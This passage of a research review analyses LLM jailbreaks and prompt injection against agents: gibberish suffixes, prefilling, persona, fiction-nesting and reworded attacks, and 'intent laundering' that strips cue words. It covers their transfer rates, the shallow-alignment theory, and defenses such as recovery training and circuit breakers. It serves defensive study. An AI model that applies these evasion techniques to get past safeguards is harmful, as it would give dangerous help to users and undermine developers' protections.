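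Other work also finds that personas carry over. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) used a genetic algorithm to develop a persona on GPT-4o mini. Compared with the original attacks in one benchmark, the same text reduced refusals by 70% on GPT-4o and 50% on Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen is the better test of transfer, because GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini come from the same developer. Counting refusals can overstate an attack's success, since a model can stop refusing without giving a harmful answer.

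### Comparing the two kinds fairly

A lenient judge can make an attack look much more transferable than it is. Angell and colleagues found that weaker judges often counted an answer as a successful jailbreak because it wasn't a refusal, even when it contained nothing harmful. This mistake may inflate the measured success rates of gibberish attacks more than those of readable ones, as Chouldechova and colleagues suspected.

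Collecting too few answers can cause the opposite error. For nearly one prompt in five, a single model's ten answers included at least one with the lowest possible score and one with the highest. A researcher who sampled only one answer to such a prompt could easily have concluded that it had failed to transfer.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* tested attacks on AI agents that could send email, move money or book travel. The attack text was in the data the agents read. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's instruction, which a program could check, so there was no need to judge answers. Because this is prompt injection rather than jailbreaking, the attacks did not have to overcome a refusal.

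The researchers compared GCG, which put gibberish on both sides of the instruction, with TAP, a relative of PAIR that uses another model to write and revise readable text. On Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded about 45% of the time and GCG about 24%. TAP's prompts also held up better when the user gave the agent a task the attack hadn't been built for.

They then took GCG attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models.

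| Target | Separate gibberish for each task | Same gibberish for all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

The gibberish prompts kept much of their effectiveness on other models in the Qwen family but lost nearly all of it on models outside the family. The researchers suggest that Gemini may share more exploitable structure with Qwen than the other commercial models do.

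TAP succeeded about 5% of the time on GPT-5, but comparing this with GCG's rate on that model isn't fair, because TAP could query GPT-5 and revise its prompts accordingly. Even so, TAP's general-purpose prompts never succeeded on GPT-5 in travel tasks, a category TAP hadn't used in its search.

Readable attacks also have to suit the model. Fake urgent orders from an administrator often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first attempt. GPT-5 usually continued with the user's task instead of following such orders, and the attacks that succeeded against it presented the attacker's goal as part of that task. Both kinds of attack are equally readable, so readability alone doesn't make an attack transferable.

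### How each kind does on current models

There is little public evidence on how well gibberish suffixes work against the newest commercial models. The results on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are among the most recent, but their developers have since released stronger models, and the attacks were prompt injections made on one small source model. These results give good reason to doubt that a suffix from a small open model will work on a leading commercial one today, but they don't provide a reliable success rate for jailbreaks.

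There is more evidence about readable attacks. The fixed disguises in Franco's tests are the closest match to a transferred suffix, because nobody adjusted them to the target, and they almost never worked on Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Prompts that another model revised after seeing the target's replies did much better. The fixed poems in the 2025 poetry study also did badly on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, though they worked well on many others. Adapting readable attacks to the target now seems to matter a great deal against well-defended models.

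An attacker who relies on transfer can't adapt a gibberish suffix to the target, so the suffix's low success rate doesn't show that the target would resist one made for it. In *Guiding not Forcing*, for example, suffixes made on Llama-3-8B worked on 2.2% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older open model, while suffixes made on Llama-2-7B-Chat itself worked on 50.8%.

### What transfer is evidence of

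Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks succeed because of a deeper flaw in how models represent text, not merely because safety training fails to generalize. Their distillation experiment is good evidence that representations matter, but mismatched generalization would also predict transfer between similar models. Two models that represent ordinary requests alike should also generalize alike from their safety training. If one represents a persona very differently from the training examples, the other probably does too, and both will have the same gap.

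Shared representations and shared training data are hard to separate as explanations for why attacks carry over. Training a student model on a teacher's answers gives the two models common data and also makes their representations more similar. The same is probably true of models within the Qwen family.

Similarity between models can't fully explain transfer, though, because it is the same in both directions, yet suffixes transferred much better one way between Llama 3.2 and Qwen than the other. Something about the suffixes or the targets must account for the difference. Meade and colleagues' results suggest that the target's safety training explains much of it, since suffixes from many different sources worked on models trained only to imitate refusals.

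Two networks can give the same output for every input but use different internal coordinates to compute it. Any text that breaks one will then break the other, but a vector added to the activations of one may have no meaningful effect in the other. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) makes this argument and proves a version of it for a simple case. It also reports attacks on language models' internal representations that jailbroke the models they were made for but failed on others. Its later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, points out that text enters language models in a shared form, as tokens, which helps explain why text jailbreaks can transfer.

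Gibberish suffixes are text, so on this account they should transfer between models that respond to them in the same way. Their uneven record suggests that models often respond differently. This would not be surprising, because developers train all their models on vast amounts of ordinary language, which forces the models to treat it similarly, but very little of that data determines how a model should respond to a string of unrelated fragments. If so, suffixes that work on only one model are better evidence of input-space brittleness than suffixes that transfer. But a suffix can also fail on a new model because that model refuses more firmly. To rule this out, researchers would have to test the suffix on models that are as vulnerable to suffixes optimized against them as the source model was to its own.

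## Does shallow alignment explain either kind of attack?

The shallow alignment theory holds that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If so, an attack only has to get past those tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) sets out the theory and tests it mainly on Llama 2 and Gemma, which both have a public base model with no safety training and a safety-trained chat model.

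### Refusals depend on their opening words

Qi and colleagues gave the Llama 2 and Gemma chat models 330 harmful requests from HEx-PHI, a test set that covers 11 kinds of harmful use. Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

To see how much these phrases matter, the researchers started the base models' answers with them. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests when it wrote the whole answer itself, but to only 2.1% when the answer began with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the same opening reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. With four other refusal openings, the rates were between 2.7% and 16.4%. The base models had presumably learned in pretraining that text that starts with a refusal usually continues that way. A developer could therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little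 more than to start its answers with a refusal.

Newer models also open their refusals in a standard way. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, found that all the refusals they collected from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash began with "I". They interpret this as a sign of shallow alignment, but it is weak evidence, because a model that had weighed the request carefully could begin its refusal the same way.

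### How deep does safety training go?

Qi and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by comparing the chat model's predictions with the base model's at each position k of a harmful answer y to a request x:

Dₖ = Σᵥ p_chat(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) · log [ p_chat(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) / p_base(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ]

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary, and Dₖ is zero if the two models make identical predictions. Suppose there are only two tokens, one compliant and one not. If the base model gives the compliant token a probability of 0.7 and the chat model gives it 0.01, the divergence is about 1.14. If those probabilities are 0.90 and 0.95, it is about 0.02.

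For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted the next words much as the base model did. This may be a general effect of chat training, since earlier work had found the same decline in contexts unrelated to safety, but it still leaves the later tokens unprotected.

Some simple arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose a model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.001, and gives the rest of the answer a probability of 0.95 once that token is in place. The probability of the whole answer is

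0.001 × 0.95 = 0.00095

or less than one in a thousand, which looks safe. But if an attacker supplies the first token, the probability is 0.95. Even an attacker who can't do that can keep asking. In 392 attempts, the model would give the harmful answer at least once about 31% of the time.

The Llama 2 chat model behaved somewhat like this. It refused nearly all the plain requests but gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time when the researchers prefilled the first 5 tokens of one, and 57.0% of the time when they prefilled 40.

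Fine-tuning provides further evidence. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and its predictions changed most at the first few tokens. Repeating the fine-tuning with a penalty that mainly discouraged changes to the first five tokens preserved most of the model's refusals. After full fine-tuning, the rate of harmful answers was 4.6% with the penalty and 88.9% without it.

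### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues give a reason why each stage of training leaves alignment shallow. When people write example refusals, they refuse from the start rather than partway through a harmful answer. In preference training, the developer scores answers that the model produces. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has almost nothing to penalize.

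Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a gradient-based explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. When a model trains on a token it already gives probability p, the gradient on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. If the model gives "I" a probability of 0.02 at the start of an answer and a later word of the refusal a probability of 0.98, the gradient is 0.98 for "I" and only 0.02 for the later word. The base model can already continue a refusal, so training mostly teaches it to start one.

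Lyu and colleagues prove that later predictions stay close to the base model's if the base model is almost certain of each later token. Real models are less certain than this: in two Llama base models, the average probability rose sharply after the opening, but to around 0.5 by the researchers' account. They reasonably point out that this is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings are possible. But at 0.5, training still pushes on a token with half its maximum strength, so this mechanism would weaken the training of later tokens without stopping it.

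*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the problem to gradients that concentrate on early tokens and argues that this happens with both imitation and preference training. If so, switching between these standard methods won't fix it.

### Training the model to recover

If shallow alignment causes these failures, making it deeper should reduce them. Qi and colleagues collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They then fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model to minimize

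−log p( r | x, h₁ … hₖ )

so that it learned to write the refusal after the first k tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time k was zero, which is ordinary refusal training, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The resulting text is odd, because it breaks off in the middle of an instruction to refuse. The researchers also trained on harmless instructions to keep the model useful, and its win rate on AlpacaEval fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

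| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, requests from AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| GCG, requests from HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings, requests from HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The gains against prefilling came from training on recoveries, not simply from more safety training. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on the same safety data with and without the harmful openings. Prefilling 25 tokens still succeeded 75.3% of the time after training on plain refusals, but only 3.8% after training on recoveries. They did not repeat the comparison for GCG, so some of GCG's decline may be due to the extra refusals.

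### What deepening leaves behind

Shallow alignment seems to explain much of GCG's success on Llama 2, but not all of it. If GCG worked only by forcing a compliant opening, a model that recovers from such openings should resist it almost completely. The deepened Llama 2 recovered from nearly all the prefilled openings, yet GCG still succeeded on almost a fifth of requests. Deepening cut the success rate of 5-token prefilling by over 90%, but cut GCG's by about 70% on AdvBench and by half on HEx-PHI. The remaining successes fit the evidence that most suffixes help even when the attacker has already supplied the opening.

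Deepening also has limits against prefilling itself. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) prefilled 500 tokens of harmful text. Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the time, while a version trained on recoveries refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. The recovery training was also fragile, as 50 steps of ordinary instruction training cut the deepened model's refusal rate under a 100-token prefill from 90% to 10%. Claude Sonnet 4, a leading commercial model of mid-2025, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. The researchers searched only the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, so they would have missed refusals that came later or were worded unusually.

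Lyu and colleagues argue that depth is the wrong target. They placed a short harmful passage partway through a refusal and let the model continue. This tests whether a safe opening is enough, though a chat user can't do it because it requires control of the model's output. The table shows how often Llama 2 continued harmfully after each of three kinds of extra training.

| Extra training | 25 harmful tokens at the start | 100 at the start | 25 inside a refusal | 100 inside a refusal |
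|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recoveries from harmful openings | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recoveries from harmful text inside refusals | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

In the top row, even a long and proper refusal gave almost no protection once harmful text followed it. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the underlying problem is the model's tendency, at any point in the answer, to continue whatever it has just been writing.

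The other two rows also fit a simpler description: recovery training works best at the positions it covered. Training on harmful openings helped less when the harmful text came later. Training on harmful text inside refusals did no better than the first method against harmful openings. Both methods trained on 50-token passages and were worse at stopping 100-token ones. This looks like mismatched generalization in the answer instead of the prompt.

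### Gibberish is the theory's leading case

Qi and colleagues offered shallow alignment as an explanation for suffixes, prefilling, unusual sampling settings and fine-tuning. They didn't test their deepened model on persuasion, role-play or rewording, although the theory sounds like a general account of jailbreaks. Among prompt attacks, it best fits the gibberish suffix, which GCG optimizes to produce a chosen opening to the answer. A fluent suffix that produced the same opening would fit equally well, because the theory doesn't depend on the suffix being gibberish.

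*Beyond Surface Alignment* applies the theory more widely, stating that nearly all recent jailbreaks exploit the reliance on early tokens. It cites evidence that refusals usually begin within the first 20 tokens. But the response to any successful jailbreak will usually lack an early refusal, whatever made the attack work. The attack may have overridden a decision to refuse, or the model may not have detected anything to refuse.

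Some readable attacks, such as prefix injection and refusal suppression, target the opening of the model's response. If shallow alignment explains why these attacks work, restoring a normal opening should stop them. It should do less against attacks that disguise the request.

An experiment by Gu and colleagues bears on this prediction. They forced the first token of every answer to be one that normally starts the model's refusals, almost always "I", and let the model write the rest. An answer that begins with "I" can still comply. On XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, the forced token raised refusals from 12.0% to 20.8% on Gemma-2 and by no more than 2 percentage points on the other three models. The table shows attack success rates with and without the forced token.

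| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix made on Llama 2 | 98% → 0% | 10% → 4% | 0% → 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 88% → 6% | 64% → 2% | 14% → 2% |
| DeepInception, which nests the request in fiction | 100% → 6% | 84% → 38% | 86% → 18% |
| ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request and nests it in another task | 100% → 46% | 96% → 38% | 78% → 40% |

Starting the response with the word "I" almost eliminated the success of refusal suppression on all three models, as the theory predicts. It also stopped GCG on Vicuna, the only one of the three on which the transferred suffixes had worked well. ReNeLLM still succeeded about 40% of the time, presumably because the prompt often gave the model no reason to continue "I" with a refusal. DeepInception's success rate was between ReNeLLM's and those of the other two attacks.

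These rates come from searching the answers for refusal phrases, a method that can be badly wrong. By this measure, the genetic-algorithm version of AutoDAN succeeded only 18% of the time on Qwen, but GPT-4 rated Qwen's answers 4.34 out of 5 for harmfulness on average. With the forced token, that average fell to 1.20. For the defended models, two people read 50 answers per model that the search had counted as harmless, and found none that turned harmful later in the answer.

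### Deepened models against readable attacks

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether deeper alignment stops readable attacks. They tested two models trained on recoveries against GCG and three attacks that produce readable text (AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP). The table gives success rates on 50 AdvBench requests. Its last column shows results for a separate defense, which they applied to the original model.

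| Model and attack | Original | Deepened | Original, asked again during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GCG | 72% | 34% | 10% |
| Llama-2-7B, AutoDAN | 58% | 2% | 4% |
| Llama-2-7B, PAIR | 18% | 6% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B, TAP | 40% | 6% | 4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GCG | 56% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemma-2-9B, AutoDAN | 92% | 94% | 6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, PAIR | 70% | 60% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B, TAP | 88% | 78% | 34% |

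On Gemma, deepening cut GCG's success rate by two thirds and hardly affected the readable attacks. Ten points is only five requests here, but the results on 100 requests from JailbreakBench were similar. There, GCG fell from 55% to 26%, PAIR from 74% to 62% and TAP from 90% to 81%, while AutoDAN stayed at 76%. We would expect this if shallow alignment explained gibberish attacks much better than readable ones.

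Llama 2 doesn't fit this pattern, because deepening helped more against its readable attacks than against GCG. The deepened Llama 2 also refused more harmless prompts, so part of the reason may be that it became more cautious in general. The deepened Gemma didn't refuse more of them, rejecting 12.8% of the safe questions in XSTest compared with 14.0% before. Lyu and colleagues also report that readable attacks on Llama 2 succeeded less often after their own training, but these attacks had rarely worked before it. PAIR's success rate fell from 7.5% to 1.0% of 200 requests, and AutoDAN had originally worked on only one request.

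### Does the answer give the model a reason to stop?

The last column of the table complicates the case against shallow alignment. At regular intervals during the answer, Zhang and colleagues inserted the chat-template tokens that normally come just before an answer, then let the model write up to 20 tokens. If it refused, they ended the answer there. The original Gemma, which had complied with 92% of the AutoDAN prompts, refused at some point on all but 6% of them. Repeated checks give a model more chances to refuse, but the method flagged only 6.2% of the safe questions in XSTest, so general caution doesn't explain the result.

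Gemma could evidently detect that most of these answers were harmful once it had written part of them, but it didn't stop. That is a form of shallow alignment, and it helps to explain why a readable attack keeps working after it has begun, but not why the model started answering. Recovery training may have failed to fix this because its examples paired harmful openings with plain requests, so the model never learned to stop partway through answering a disguised one.

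This defense works only if the answer looks harmful. With PAIR and TAP, between a quarter and a third of the attacks on Gemma got past every check. Some disguises may carry over into the answer. For example, a question about how people did something in the past may get an answer that reads like a history lesson throughout. If every sentence looks as innocent as the request, the answer shows no more sign of harm at the 200th token than at the first, so deeper alignment of this kind can't help.

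### Putting the decision first

Shallow alignment can also be the basis for a defense. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, reasoned that if the start of an answer determines the rest, the model should use that start to decide whether to comply. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to assess what the user really wants, write down a decision to comply or refuse, and then reply. In one version, reinforcement learning rewarded decisions that matched the known nature of the conversation.

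The attacks in this study were readable and spread a harmful request over several messages, each of which could look innocent. The table shows results for the version with the simple reward.

| Measure | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, average of five attack sets | 59.9% | 90.4% | 46.1% | 93.4% |
| Safe answers to attacks written by people | 38.0% | 58.5% | 22.3% | 75.2% |
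| Refusals of harmless prompts in XSTest | 10.0% | 20.4% | 7.2% | 26.4% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts in XSB | 30.0% | 54.4% | 15.6% | 56.8% |

Training the models to imitate safe answers to the same conversations raised the average only to 75.9% on Llama and 59.9% on Qwen, so the gains didn't come from the data alone. Some of the gains probably came from greater caution, since both trained models refused more than half of the harmless prompts in XSB. Attacks written by people still succeeded on more than 40% of attempts against Llama.

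Ma and colleagues found that training had changed the models mostly in the short passage before the reply. When they forced the decision in that passage to be a refusal, the reply was safe every time, even before training. By Qi and colleagues' definition, the trained models are still shallowly aligned, yet they resist readable attacks much better than before. This suggests that these attacks worked mainly because the model made the wrong decision, and less because it made that decision at the start.

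### The other meaning of "shallow"

People also call safety training shallow when they mean that the model has learned to react to suspicious wording instead of harm. That fault is in how the model judges the request, whereas Qi and colleagues' theory is about how it produces the answer, and a model can have either fault without the other. For example, a model that judges every request correctly might still be unable to stop after someone prefills the start of a harmful answer, and a model that can stop at any point might fail to see the harm in a politely worded request.

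Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, provide the most striking evidence that models rely on wording. They observed that the requests in standard test sets are full of phrases real criminals would rarely use, such as "without getting caught". They removed these cues from the requests, kept the intent and details, and tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The average attack success rate rose from about 4% to 88% on AdvBench and from about 11% to 79% on HarmBench. An answer counted as a success only if the judge found it both unsafe and practical.

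However, the rewriting also moved real people and institutions into invented settings, such as the world of a game. The models may have responded to the fictional setting as much as to the milder words. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* describes a narrower test that removed trigger words from AdvBench requests and kept their source and phrasing the same. Neither the refusal rate nor the model's internal harm score changed. One of the models refused every request in both versions, so the test could not have detected a small effect in that model. Alarming words had a clear effect only on harmless prompts. The model refused 59% of these prompts with such words and 8% without them.

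The two results are compatible if models can recognize harm in a plainly stated request without the usual alarming words, but often miss it when the setting also changes. The needless refusals show that wording still influences them. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* compared a model's activations on requests with its activations on harmless phrases from its harmful training examples. The harmless requests it refused were closer to those phrases than the requests it accepted were.

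Readable attacks that disguise a request mostly support this second meaning of "shallow", while those that dictate the opening of the answer support Qi and colleagues' theory. The second meaning is hard to separate from mismatched generalization, because a model that relies on familiar cues will fail on requests that lack them. Shida and colleagues hold that safety training only makes existing refusal patterns more likely. If so, a new disguise can similarly succeed because it doesn't trigger any of those patterns, however deep into the answer a refusal would otherwise have reached.

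## Does training against one kind protect against the other?

If gibberish and readable attacks exploit the same weakness, training that repairs it should stop both. Researchers can test this by training a model against one kind of attack and then trying the other. This gives stronger evidence than comparing success rates or activations, because it changes the model and shows which attacks depended on the part that changed.

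The results can still mislead about whether the two kinds exploit the same weakness. A model may learn to recognize only the attacks in its training data, so the other kind keeps working even if the weakness is shared. Or it may learn to refuse nearly everything, which stops both kinds whether or not they share a weakness.

The usual method, adversarial training, adds attacks to the training data and teaches the model to respond properly to them. Many researchers regard it as the strongest defense for image classifiers, but Jain and colleagues noted in 2023 that it protects against only a narrow class of attacks. They tried variants on language models and concluded that the problem was still open. One obstacle was the amount of computation needed to generate attacks. An attack on an image can take as few as one to five gradient computations, and they estimated that GCG needs 100,000 to a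 million times as much computation as attacks in computer vision.

### Training on gibberish

*HarmBench* (2024), a comparison of 18 attack methods on 33 models, also introduced R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which trains a model against GCG. GCG took about 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters, so the researchers kept a pool of 180 attack prompts instead of starting afresh each time. At each training step, they took eight prompts from the pool, improved them with five steps of GCG against the current version of the model, and updated the model to reduce

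−log(1 − p(t | x)) − log p(r | x)

Here x is the attack prompt, t is GCG's target text and r is a fixed refusal. If GCG has raised the probability of t to 0.9, the first term is 2.3, and it falls to 0.1 once training lowers that probability to 0.1. A third term rewards good answers to ordinary instructions, so that the model stays useful.

The researchers started from the base version of Mistral-7B, so there is no earlier version of the same chat model to compare against. The closest comparison is Zephyr-7B, which has the same base model and a similar chat-training recipe but answers most harmful requests even without an attack. The table shows success rates on 400 harmful requests.

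| Attack | Zephyr-7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 66% | 14.2% |
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoPrompt | 60.5% | 5.5% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN (genetic algorithm) | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| Persuasion | 32.9% | 24.3% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% |
| TAP prompts made for another model | 69.3% | 54.3% |

The gap is even wider on the 200 "standard" requests, which exclude copyright and need no background material. R2D2 answered 1% of these when asked plainly and none with a gibberish GCG suffix, but it answered 57.5% when PAIR rewrote them and 76.5% when TAP did.

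R2D2 protects against some readable attacks much better than others. The success rates of handwritten jailbreaks and AutoDAN fell by nearly four fifths, about as much as the rate for plain requests, while those of persuasion, PAIR and TAP fell by about a quarter or less. A handwritten jailbreak normally adds text around the request without changing its wording, whereas persuasion, PAIR and TAP reword the request. R2D2 may have become better at refusing a recognizable harmful request, whatever surrounds it, without becoming much better at recognizing a reworded one. PAIR and TAP can also revise their prompts after a refusal, but that can't fully explain why they still work, because TAP prompts made for another model succeeded more than half the time.

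It is also odd that R2D2 answered fewer requests with a GCG suffix than the 14.2% it answered without one. The gibberish apparently made the model more likely to refuse, perhaps because it had learned to treat such text as a warning sign. If so, the training taught R2D2 to spot gibberish but did not necessarily repair the weakness that gibberish exploits.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, also found that R2D2 often refused requests phrased as commands, even "Tell me a story", but answered the same requests, harmless or harmful, when they were phrased as polite questions. They attribute this to the training data, in which harmful requests tend to be commands. If they are right, R2D2's refusals depend partly on a grammatical form that GCG leaves intact and PAIR can easily change.

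### Training on changes that aren't text

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the expensive search for attack prompts with something much cheaper. A language model converts each token to a vector, called an embedding, before it does anything else. Instead of swapping tokens, the researchers added a small vector δᵢ to each token's embedding, choosing the δᵢ that made a harmful answer ŷ most likely while keeping each one shorter than a fixed length ε. They then trained the model to give a safe answer y despite the change, by reducing

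−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ)

This is called continuous adversarial training. Unlike tokens, embeddings can change gradually, so ten gradient steps are enough to find δ. The whole process took at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives the same reason for using altered embeddings, which is that finding strong jailbreak prompts takes a lot of computation.

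The altered embeddings don't correspond to any text, readable or not, which makes this a more neutral test than R2D2. Altering embeddings probably still has more in common with GCG than with readable attacks, since it and GCG both adjust the prompt piece by piece to make a chosen answer likely. In one set of models, the loss on altered embeddings correlated at 0.99 with the loss under GCG.

The protection carried over to readable attacks on some models. PAIR succeeded 10% of the time on a version of Zephyr with this training, compared with 40% on R2D2. The training helped protect Gemma against GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, but PAIR still often succeeded on Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. A variant based on preference training stopped every GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR attack on Phi-3-mini. On Gemma, the same fine-tuning without the altered embeddings did not make the model more robust. These tests used only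 40 harmful requests, so rates of 10% and 40% represent four and 16 successes.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made similar changes deeper in the network. For each harmful request, they searched for small changes to the prompt's activations at four layers that would make a harmful answer likely and a refusal unlikely. They then trained the model to refuse despite these changes. On Llama-3-8B, they also altered the embeddings, and they compared the result with refusal training that used no attacks.

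| Llama-3-8B | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.7% | 8.9% | 48.8% |
| Plain refusal training | 3.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Altered embeddings and activations | 0.9% | 3.3% | 6.8% |

Plain refusal training cut GCG's success rate by 80%, although the training included no gibberish. PAIR became somewhat more successful. One explanation is that the extra training made refusals so likely that GCG's search could no longer overcome them. That wouldn't help against PAIR if the model didn't treat the rewritten request as something to refuse.

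Changing the embeddings and activations helped against both readable and gibberish attacks. The trained model still answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones, so general caution doesn't explain the improvement. Its MMLU score fell slightly, from 63.8% to 61.3%.

These success rates are low partly because the judge was strict. With *HarmBench*'s judge, GCG succeeded on the original model 59.6% of the time instead of 19.7%, and PAIR 54.0% instead of 8.9%. Sheshadri and colleagues say the methods compare similarly under both judges.

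A developer can also train on altered embeddings and text attacks together. *MixAT* (2025) reports that training on only one of them limits how well the protection generalizes, and that combining them makes models considerably more robust. *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced R2D2, had suggested that training might need several different attacks.

### Training on the harmful answer itself

Andy Zou, who led the work on GCG, also led an attempt to build a defense without choosing which attacks to train against. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a model needs much the same internal states to write a harmful answer, whatever the prompt, so if training makes those states unusable, the developer doesn't have to anticipate the attacks.

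Their method compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. Let h be the original's activations on harmful text and h′ the new model's, and let g and g′ be the same for ordinary text. Training reduces a weighted sum of

max(0, cos(h′, h)) and ‖g′ − g‖

The first term is zero once the new activations on harmful text are at right angles to the old ones. For example, (4, −3) is at right angles to h = (3, 4). The second term keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. For Llama-3-8B, which refuses most harmful requests, the researchers removed the requests and trained on the harmful answers alone.

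On Mistral-7B, circuit breakers cut the success rate of GCG from 88.7% to 11.2%, of PAIR from 69.5% to 23.3%, and of handwritten jailbreaks from 77.4% to 6.8%. In the same tests, GCG succeeded 7.8% of the time against R2D2, a model trained specifically on GCG, which is slightly less often than against the model with circuit breakers. PAIR succeeded against R2D2 much more often, 59.9% of the time.

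Prefilling worked 46.9% of the time on R2D2, six times as often as GCG. On the Llama 2 model trained to recover from harmful openings, GCG worked far more often than prefilling. Resisting a gibberish suffix and recovering from a bad opening are evidently different abilities, but a developer can train a model to do both.

### Linking recognition to refusal

Chua and colleagues built a training method on their finding that readable attacks suppress a model's harmfulness signal, its refusal signal or both. They call it HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling). It measures p_harm, the cosine similarity between the activations at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref, the similarity between the activations at the template tokens and the refusal direction. For a harmful request, the main part of the loss is

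max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

If a harmful request scores 0.6 for harmfulness but 0.1 for refusal, the loss is 0 for harmfulness plus 0.4 for refusal, and training pushes the refusal signal up. For a harmless request, the loss is positive whenever either score is above zero. The method applies the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the answer, so a model that fails to detect the harm in the prompt can still react to it while writing. Two other loss terms train the model to refuse explicitly and keep its predictions on harmless prompts close to the original model's.

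This formula raises both signals on harmful requests and lowers both on harmless ones, but it doesn't make one depend on the other. Even so, after training, the two directions had become more similar in the layers that HARC targets.

The researchers tested HARC on PAIR, persuasion, DeepInception (which nests the request in fiction) and CodeAttack (which disguises it as programming). Their "success rate" is an average rating from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.25 could therefore mean that a quarter of the answers were fully harmful, or that every answer was vague and rated 2 out of 5. The table also shows a version trained on the same data with plain refusals only.

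| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Plain refusals | HARC | Qwen2.5-7B | Plain refusals | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.470 | 0.047 | 0.060 | 0.748 | 0.157 | 0.140 |
| Persuasion | 0.655 | 0.037 | 0.010 | 0.728 | 0.275 | 0.040 |
| DeepInception | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.637 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| CodeAttack | 0.350 | 0.455 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.505 | 0.340 |
| Average | 0.430 | 0.157 | 0.092 | 0.632 | 0.257 | 0.133 |
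| Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 33.9% | 2.6% |
| Harmless prompts refused, CoCoNot | 7.4% | 27.5% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 40.9% | 4.2% |

HARC cut the average score by a factor of 4.67 on Llama and 4.75 on Qwen, without the jump in wrongful refusals that came with plain refusal training. A fairer control removes only the terms for the two signals and keeps the term that preserves behavior on harmless prompts. On Llama, this control scored 0.180 for PAIR and 0.130 for persuasion and refused 6.5% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, so the signal terms do help.

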